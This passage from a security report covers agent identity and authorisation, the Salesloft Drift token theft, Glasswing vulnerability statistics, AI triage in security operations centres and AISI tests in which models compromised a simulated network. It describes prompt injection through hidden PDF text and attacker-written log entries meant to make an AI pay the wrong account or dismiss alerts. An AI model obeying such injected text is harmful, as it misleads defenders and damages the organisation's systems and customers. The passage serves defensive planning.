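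In *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary*, Vigfusson agrees with checking each action but asks whether companies should infer a person's intent or demand cryptographic proof of it. Vigfusson is chief technology officer of Keystrike, which sells a product based on cryptographic proof. A signature can prove that a particular person approved a particular request, which is better evidence than a pattern of behaviour, but it proves less when an agent chooses its own steps. For example, a handler who signs a request to settle the burst-pipe claim has not approved the account number that the agent took from the white text in the PDF.

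A company could also keep AI out of the authorisation decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy kernel that applies written rules and is separate from the agent's reasoning. The kernel receives the actor's identity, the action, the resource and the context, and returns a decision and a list of obligations. At the insurer, it might allow a payment above $5,000 on condition that a handler approves it and the system writes an audit record. The researchers work for SuperAgentX AI, so they have a product to promote, but the approach would suit a company that has to explain its decisions to a regulator. However, the kernel can stop only the actions that its rules cover.

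### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 shows how much damage an attacker can do with an integration's permissions. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. OAuth is a standard that lets one service use another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password.

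Attackers obtained these tokens and used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and other credentials that would give access to other systems. They didn't need to trick the chat agent, and they didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

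The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a vaguer figure, which is perhaps safer to quote because "potentially affected" can include companies that lost nothing.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known theft. On 28 August, Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. It had found that the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't read email in other accounts at the same company.

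The Salesforce tokens gave access to far more. It's hard to see why a sales chat agent would need to export support cases in bulk, though Larsen and colleagues don't call the tokens too broad. Narrower tokens would have reduced the loss even if stolen in the same way. Short lifetimes alone would have helped less, because the attackers also had refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

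Simple fixed rules could have stopped much of this. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google published as signs of the attack, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. If Salesforce had accepted each customer's Drift tokens only from Drift's servers, it would have rejected requests from all 18. A cap on exports would have caught the rest sooner. Beyond Zero could apply either rule, but a customer can't run its own reasoning engine inside Salesforce. Valente and Zalewski ask suppliers of online software to let customers' systems make such decisions. Much of the industry would need to cooperate for this to work.

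### NIST's work on agent identity

A system can enforce rules about agents only if it can tell which agent is acting and for whom. In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on this problem. The draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers ways to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and log what it does. It also covers tracking where an agent's data came from, which CaMeL addresses inside a single assistant.

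Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. One of the hardest is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They focus on agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The August blog post gives firmer advice. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. It warns against lending agents an employee's password or giving them long-lived keys, and recommends narrow tokens that work only with the intended service. For the burst-pipe claim, an arrangement along these lines could work as follows:

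1. The assistant proves its own identity with a certificate that the insurer issued to that program. An existing standard called SPIFFE covers this step.
2. It asks the insurer's authorisation server for permission to queue a payment on the handler's behalf.
3. The server checks that the handler is working on the claim. It issues a token that names the handler, the assistant and the claim, works only with the payment system and expires after five minutes.
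4. The assistant presents the token and proves that it holds a matching private key. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without that key.
5. The payment system checks the token and records that the assistant queued the payment for this handler.

If the assistant had used the handler's own login, the log would have recorded only that the handler made the payment. An investigator could not have told whether the handler was dishonest or the assistant had been hijacked.

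The white text in the PDF could still lead the agent to misuse a valid token. To prevent that, the authorisation server can add the account number from the customer's verified record to the token, and the payment system can then reject any other account. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, allows this sort of detail. Agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account are harder to control, and NIST recommends confining them to a hardened environment such as a sandbox.

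NIST has made more progress on tokens than on agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for protecting tokens, which cover how services issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a blog post by Galluzzo (2026), reports that the February paper received more than 600 formal responses. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

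In mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project description was still to come, so companies don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

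### A smaller version for the insurer

Google had advantages that few companies share. It had spent years building device inventories and access checks for BeyondCorp, and it writes many of the applications its staff use. It also had a pressing need, with hundreds of thousands of workers and, by Valente's account, millions of agents. Valente admits that checking every action "seemed like overkill at first", and it may still be overkill for an insurer with 300 handlers.

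But the insurer's claims system already lists the handler assigned to each claim, which is a better record than most of what Google has to infer. A fixed rule can therefore allow an agent to open a claim file only when it is working for that handler. When a handler is off sick, a manager can reassign the claims or approve a day's access. For claims work, this gives the insurer much of what Beyond Zero is meant to provide, without an AI judge or monitoring of what people read in another window. This approach would help less in departments with less orderly records, such as strategy or marketing.

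Separate agent identities and short-lived tokens should come first, because every later check depends on them. Fixed rules for payments and bulk exports can follow, including limits on what outside services such as Drift may download. If the insurer then wants an AI engine to look for unusual behaviour, it can run the engine for a month without letting it interrupt anyone. The security team can count how many of the challenges the engine would have issued were false. The engine isn't ready to interrupt handlers if they would have got four false challenges a day.

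## Project Glasswing: using AI to find and fix software flaws

The rules that limit the insurer's agents run in ordinary software, and a flaw in that software can let an attacker bypass them. AI has made such flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but the company knew of only 629 that maintainers (the people who look after the software) had fixed.

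### Who got the model, and why others didn't

AI systems had already found and patched software flaws without human help in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA (2025) reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The teams didn't have to persuade busy volunteer maintainers to read reports and accept patches, which has turned out to be the slow part.

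Glasswing started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Early finds included a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

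Anthropic restricted access because a model that can find a flaw can often write the program that exploits it. In June the company added about 150 organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had still not released the model generally because, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

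The restriction could only give the partners a temporary head start. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, so the value of the head start depends on how much the partners fix before then.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts there was much of a head start. He calls the launch a public relations success, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Outside testers, however, did report that Mythos was ahead. The security company XBOW tested it on attacks on websites and called it a "significant step up over all existing models." That result doesn't establish how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, and Anthropic mostly compared it with its own earlier models.

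### From a suspicion to a patch

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos built an attack that could forge certificates, so a criminal could have put up a fake banking website that looked genuine to the visitor's browser. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

A flaw like this starts as a candidate, a problem that a Claude model suspects. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends maintainers some reports without that check, sometimes because they have asked for everything at once. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the number at each stage on 2 November.

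| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything a model suspected, before any check |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | About one candidate in six |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Real flaws, including known ones and ones the maintainers won't fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports that an outside firm has checked |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports without that check, which may be wrong |
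| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Flaws with a released fix, which users may not have installed |

Anthropic's often-quoted true positive rate of 94.2% is the third number divided by the second. It doesn't cover the other 31,590 candidates.

The outside firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has reported through them. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it has lacked the capacity to report. The outside firms had not checked 63% of the reports that maintainers received. Maintainers who ask for unchecked reports get them faster but have to find out for themselves which ones are wrong.

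### What the ledger counts as fixed

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash of the finding's details, which reveals nothing useful to an attacker. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can hash them again to confirm that nobody has changed them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the counts that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck took from the ledger. The explanations of what the counts mean come mostly from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

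| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | Anthropic hasn't told the maintainer yet |
| Disclosed | 4,866 | The maintainer has the report, but the ledger shows no fix |
| Fixed | 217 | Anthropic's glossary has no definition |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings |
| Withdrawn | 419 | Mistaken, already known, or replaced by a corrected entry |

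Anthropic reported the 217 fixed entries and the 629 patched flaws on the same day. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, treats the 217 as part of the 629, which also includes fixes from maintainers who never answered the report. The larger number is therefore probably the better measure of fixes, although Anthropic should explain the difference.

The choice of count matters most for the trend in fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between early September and 2 November, and calls the numbers damning. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September. By that measure, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws in the same two months.

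The number of duplicates also rose, from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary doesn't support that, because it counts findings somebody else already knew about as withdrawn, not as duplicates. Anthropic found that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so maintainers of some projects presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

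Even with the better number, maintainers have fixed only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. They fixed 208 in two months, and at that rate clearing the other 4,458 would take more than three and a half years, even with no new reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or too trivial to need a fix and many are recent. But it's still growing, since the number of reports in the ledger more than doubled over the same two months.

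Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment before publication. The closest thing to a reply is its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to respond, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason is weaker now, because in November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

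The partners' own software, which the ledger leaves out, seems to be in better shape. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had paid staff fixing their own code, so they didn't have to report flaws to someone else and wait for a fix. The figures come from Anthropic, but this explanation is plausible and suggests that the shortage is of people who know the code and have time to change it.

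### curl and the cost of a wrong report

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a huge range of other software. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports. Of the 34 that had become public by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine had not yet been assessed. So at most 15 of the 34 (44%) were real vulnerabilities, far below 94.2%.

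VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2% rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because curl is a single project that experts had already searched unusually hard for bugs, and Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer thinks no attacker could use it. But maintainers decide what gets fixed, so it is their judgement that predicts how much work a report will cause and how much good it will do.

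The models also overrate severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. A company that runs its own AI scanner should expect similarly inflated ratings and have an engineer re-rate each finding before anyone drops other work to fix it.

Reproducing each flaw before reporting it seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that does this. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported, and the method may not scale to 5,000 reports.

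In October Anthropic took the opposite approach with OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers the model's findings without human review (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects have to ask for it, and Anthropic advises that it suits those already keeping up with verified reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). That condition makes the offer reasonable, but few volunteer projects are likely to meet it.

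### Shorter deadlines

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before making it public, and 45 days for any other flaw, down from 90 days for both. The limit stays at seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay secret for months, but if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

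This is a good argument for speed, but a deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to work on a patch. If no patch exists on day 30, users learn that they have a flaw they can't fix. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average necessarily leaves out flaws that haven't been patched. The policy does allow a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and longer for software that is hard to update.

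Companies that only use the software also get less time to install patches. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, down from 45. If the insurer installs patches once a quarter and they come out evenly over the year, two-thirds of them will still be uninstalled when the details appear, compared with half under the old rule. Attackers can also work out a flaw from the patch itself, as LiteLLM's developers assume they now do, so companies may have less than 30 days.

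### A hundred thousand flaws, and the few that attackers use

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, and puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. (VulnCheck's own count of published CVEs was 93,450 on 9 November, so the two totals probably don't count quite the same thing.)

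At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers have used between 1,300 and 1,400 of these flaws, or about 30 a week. No single company runs all the affected products. If 5% of the flaws are in software the insurer runs, the insurer has had about 5,000 to deal with since January, and attackers have exploited about 70 of those somewhere, or one or two a week.

The insurer can't fix only those 70, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. The share also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and flaws published in October have had little time to attract any. If the insurer had to treat three flaws as urgent for every one that attackers use, it would have had 210 urgent cases so far this year, or between four and five a week, which a small team can manage.

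VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it traces to Anthropic, and argues from this that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the low number could also mean that Glasswing succeeded, since its purpose was to get flaws fixed before attackers knew about them.

To rank the flaws, the insurer should begin with its own systems rather than the published severity score. Microsoft and the US vulnerability database gave EchoLeak quite different scores, and neither could know what the insurer keeps behind the affected software. A possible order is:

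| Which flaws come first | Example at the insurer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and the insurer runs an affected version | A flaw in the AI gateway that CISA has listed | The same day, by patching or disconnecting |
| Outsiders can reach it, directly or through a file they send | A flaw in the program that opens customers' PDFs | Three days |
| Only insiders can reach it, but it opens something valuable | A flaw in the model server | Two weeks |
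| Everything else | A crash in a drawing program | The next monthly update |

The targets are illustrative. Within each row, the team can sort flaws by their score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free public estimate of how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's catalogue is a good source for the first row but can't be the only one, because it had no entry for the Ray flaw that attackers used in two long campaigns.

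### What the insurer has to change

Any such ranking needs an inventory of software components. When someone announces a flaw in a library, the team has to find every program that contains the library, including those that got it through another package, as often happened with LiteLLM. The insurer's build system can automatically list the components in software the insurer builds. For software it buys, the insurer has to ask the supplier for a list, and should write that requirement into the contract.

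Patching is usually slow because of testing. In *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Krebs reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. Installing these fixes takes less work than their number suggests, because a Windows update bundles many of them into one installation. But if one fix breaks the claims application, the insurer has to choose between keeping the application working and getting all the other fixes.

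Suppose the insurer has 40 products that each need an update every month, and a person spends half a day testing each one. That takes 20 working days, one employee's whole month, and leaves no time for urgent patches. Automated tests could instead install each update on a copy of the system, replay a few hundred old claims and compare the results. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each report, the month's testing takes 10 hours. Writing the tests takes a lot of work at first, and an old system with no test copy may have to wait for automated testing.

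The insurer can then deploy the update in stages, installing it on 5% of its machines, waiting a few hours for errors, and continuing automatically if there are none. It also needs to be able to restore the previous version quickly, since a team that can undo a bad patch in minutes doesn't need to test as much. Security fixes should skip the three-day wait for new packages once the team has confirmed that the release is a security fix.

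Some software can't be patched, such as a policy system whose supplier closed years ago. The insurer can put it on its own network segment, let only the claims application connect to it, and block its access to the internet. An attacker would then have to take over the claims application to reach the policy system. This is a stopgap, and the inventory should name someone responsible for replacing the system.

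Anthropic gives companies similar advice and concedes that none of it is new. It recommends faster testing and deployment of patches, multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and full logs. All of these except faster patching help even against flaws that nobody has found yet, which is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on patching.

### Paying for the fixing

The insurer depends on open-source maintainers it has never met. Anthropic's launch package included $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, compared with $100 million in credits for using its model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. Maintainers can use credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports where it can.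 But someone still has to check that the patch is right and maintain it afterwards, and credits don't pay for that person's time.

A company with 300 claims handlers can't fix this, but it can pick the few small projects that its most exposed systems rely on, and help fund their upkeep or lend them an engineer for a few days each month. If it scans open-source code with AI, it should reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and attach a tested patch before reporting anything, so that it doesn't just add to the maintainers' backlog.

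### Proofs for 123 libraries

Another way to reduce patching is to show that software doesn't contain a particular kind of flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

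A test looks for failures on some of a program's inputs, while a proof covers every input within stated limits. Someone first chooses a property, such as the program never reading memory outside the space set aside for it, and writes it in a formal language. Claude then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks each step. If Claude makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, so users don't have to trust the model. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

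Each proof covers only the property someone wrote down. One of the 123 proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, mistakes in the insurer's own code that calls the library, or software that runs several tasks at once, since the test programs run only one at a time. If the library changes, someone has to check the proof again and perhaps repair it.

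Memory errors make up most of the flaws published in Anthropic's ledger, so ruling them out would remove a lot of patching, but some dangerous flaws would remain. One of the two Anthropic-credited flaws that attackers are known to have used was in Ghost, a publishing program. It let anyone read Ghost's database through SQL injection without logging in. Even a correct proof that Ghost never misuses memory would not have stopped the attack. When a supplier tells the insurer that its software is "formally verified", the insurer should ask which property the supplier proved, for which version and under what limits.

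## AI in the security operations centre: what trials have measured

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that detect, investigate and respond to attacks, including those that patches and proofs don't stop, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password. Companies now add AI to most of this work, and trials have found that analysts with AI are faster and more accurate. Nearly all of those trials come from companies that sell the AI tools, and they measured people working with AI rather than AI acting alone.

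### From an alert to a locked account

At 2 a.m. a claims handler's account at the insurer logs in from a new country and opens 300 claims. Monitoring software matches this activity against its rules and raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, deciding within a few minutes whether to dismiss it or look further. Most alerts are dismissed at this stage because they have a harmless cause, such as an employee travelling or a program running a backup.

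If the alert still looks malicious, the analyst investigates. Login records, the handler's mailbox and the programs running on the laptop may show how the intruder got in and what else they reached. The last urgent step is containment, such as locking the account or disconnecting the laptop before the intruder gets further.

During triage, an AI system can rank alerts or dismiss them. During an investigation, it can search the logs, explain an unfamiliar script and draft the report. It can also recommend a containment action or, if the company allows it, carry one out. Mistakes do more harm at the later stages, since a poor summary wastes a few minutes but a wrongly locked account stops somebody working.

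The main attraction of AI for security operations centres (SOCs) is that it could help them handle the volume of alerts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) describes SOCs struggling with a continuous stream of alerts from very different systems. It also warns that cloud-hosted models bring delay, token costs and legal problems over where data may go. These legal problems matter to the insurer because its logs contain customers' names and claim numbers.

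### Trials with analysts

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts investigated simulated alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, but it announced the study jointly with Dropzone in *New CSA study finds AI improves analyst accuracy, speed and consistency* (2025).

Microsoft staff ran the other main trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) recruited participants from outside the company and gave a random half of them Microsoft's security assistant. All participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and worked out how to respond. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* gives the results for experienced analysts, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders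 be 73% more accurate* gives those for newcomers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a newer, narrower tool that sorts suspicious emails that employees report.

| Trial | Participants | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | More than 140 people | 45 to 61% faster | 22 to 29% better |
| Microsoft's assistant, 2024 | Analysts new to the career | 26% faster | 44% better |
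| Microsoft's assistant, 2024 | 147 security professionals | 22% faster | 7% better |
| Microsoft's phishing agent, 2025 | Analysts sorting reported emails | Up to 6.5 times as many real attacks found per minute | 77% better |

The 2024 results are out of date because the models tested are now several generations old. Newcomers gained far more accuracy than experienced analysts, and that pattern may still hold. If it does, a junior team would probably benefit more than an experienced one.

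Bono found that the agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue drove the gains, including the figure of 6.5. Putting the likeliest attacks first helps an analyst find more of them per minute at the start. For an analyst who reads the whole queue, the order doesn't increase the number of attacks found, though finding them sooner is useful. If the 77% accuracy gain is a relative increase in correct verdicts, the control group was right at most about 56% of the time, which is a low starting point.

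Random assignment makes the Microsoft trials decent evidence that the tools helped with those tasks. But a vendor chooses the tasks and usually decides which results to publish. The Alliance's choice of alerts also limits its result. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study used escalated alerts, where a person has to validate a malicious finding. Analysts spend most of their day on alerts that are never escalated.

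Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, calls field experiments the gold standard but notes that they are harder to measure. There seem to be no independent field trials with working analysts, even from 2026. The closest substitutes are benchmarks, in which researchers run a model on stored alerts without analysts.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on alerts from two collections of recorded network traffic. On one collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every real attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless alerts, or 8%. GPT-5 wrongly flagged fewer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but 50 alerts are too few to establish a low error rate. Showing a rate below 1% would require about 300 harmless alerts with no errors.

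*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system called AIDA on 1,247 alerts, using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. AIDA sent 18.4% of the alerts for investigation and dismissed the rest. Of the roughly 1,018 alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless and about seven were attacks.

Whether 99.3% accuracy is good depends on how common attacks are. In a 300-alert subset of the same test, 54 alerts came from attacks, so a system that dismissed every alert would have been right 82% of the time. In a company where one alert in a thousand comes from an attack, that system would be right 99.9% of the time and still catch no attacks. A buyer should therefore ask what share of real attacks a product catches, and what share of harmless alerts it flags, when tested on alerts like the company's own.

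### Ten real attacks in 10,000 alerts

Take a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its AI catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. It therefore flags 9.5 real alerts a day on average, along with 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. The share of flags that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

So of about 110 flags, 9 or 10 are real. As in the Beyond Zero example, false alarms dominate because attacks are so rare.

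| Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 799 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

The 1% system helps greatly with triage. Reading 10,000 alerts at two minutes each takes 333 hours, or more than 40 working days for one analyst. Reviewing 110 flags, even at 15 minutes each, takes under 28 hours, which three or four analysts can manage in a day.

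The same system would be too disruptive to use for automatic containment. If every flag disconnected a laptop and each laptop took half an hour to restore, staff would lose about 50 hours of work a day to false alarms. After a week of this, somebody would switch the system off, and it might then be off during a real attack.

Requiring a second piece of evidence greatly reduces false alarms. If a separate check also flags 1% of the harmless cases and 80% of the real ones, both checks together will flag about one uncompromised machine a day and between seven and eight compromised ones. The checks have to be independent, because two models reading the same log will often make the same mistake. A decoy account that no employee has any reason to use provides better evidence, since almost any login to it is suspicious.

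The AI also dismisses one real alert every two days in this example. An analyst who rereads 100 random dismissals a day would find one of these missed alerts about every 200 days, so spot checks are a poor way to measure misses. The SOC can learn more by running harmless simulated attacks and counting how many the AI flags. A real intrusion usually sets off several alerts, so one wrong dismissal may not hide the whole attack.

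### How much time defenders have

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. Unlike an easier network that a model first beat in April, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and they worked without human help.

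GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, never succeeded. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

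Several conditions made the job easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no SOC or human or AI responders. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked patches from September onward.

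The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

This test doesn't show whether a working SOC would have caught the models. They spent hours running experiments on the network, which may well have set off alerts, but nobody was there to read them. The times do show the danger of leaving a SOC unstaffed. If the insurer's analysts go home at 6 p.m. and return at 8 a.m., the fastest run fits easily into one night. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run fits into the insurer's 62-hour unstaffed weekend.

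This supports round-the-clock cover more than it supports taking people out of the decision. An on-call analyst who answers in 15 minutes is quick enough for an attack that takes five hours. But some thefts are much faster. The LiteLLM malware began collecting credentials as soon as it ran, so 15 minutes may be too long to prevent the theft of keys.

Real attackers are speeding up too. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of patches. By 24 November, the UK's NCSC was describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They are therefore a much more familiar problem than Zero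 Energy, and ordinary monitoring has a fair chance of detecting them.

### The defender's AI as a target

AI in a security operations centre reads text that attackers wrote. Anyone can type anything into the username box of a login page, and the log records that text with the failed attempt. File names, email subjects and web requests reach the logs in similar ways. An attacker could use them for indirect prompt injection, perhaps claiming that the activity is a scheduled security test, and the model might then dismiss the alert. A cleverer attacker might try to make the AI treat a payment server as infected, so that the organisation's own defences take it offline.

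The insurer can use the same split as for repair estimates, so that the model reading the raw logs can only return a verdict from a fixed list. An attacker can still cause a wrong verdict, so written rules should limit the actions a verdict can trigger. One rule might prevent any model from dismissing an alert about an administrator's account.

The insurer should review the tool's permissions as carefully as its prompts. To investigate, the tool may need to read every log and many mailboxes, and to contain an attack it may need to lock accounts and run commands on any machine. A thief with its credentials would have most of the access that the Zero Energy models spent 15 hours trying to get. LiteLLM's security scanner was dangerous for the same reason. The insurer should give the part that investigates and the part that contains attacks separate identities, limit the first to read-only access,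 and store records of both where neither can change them.

In its guidance on agents, the NCSC warns companies not to rely on prompts alone, according to the technology news site Digit. It recommends combining prompts with technical controls and naming people who are responsible for what an agent does. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC also wants an emergency shutdown. In a SOC, the shutdown has to work without the AI and keep ordinary alerts running, or an attacker who triggers it will leave the team without those alerts.

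### What to automate

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether an action helped, and a wrong one can take down the live system it was meant to protect. Martin's September article reports that Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and wants a person to be accountable for each action.

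That last demand seems too strict for small actions, and the NCSC has bigger plans itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a proposed national system in which AI agents find and contain attackers, with automated blocking. The more useful part of Chismon's advice is a set of five properties for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For the insurer, they might lead to something like this:

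| Action | Cost if the AI is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs and summarise an alert | An analyst loses a few minutes | AI |
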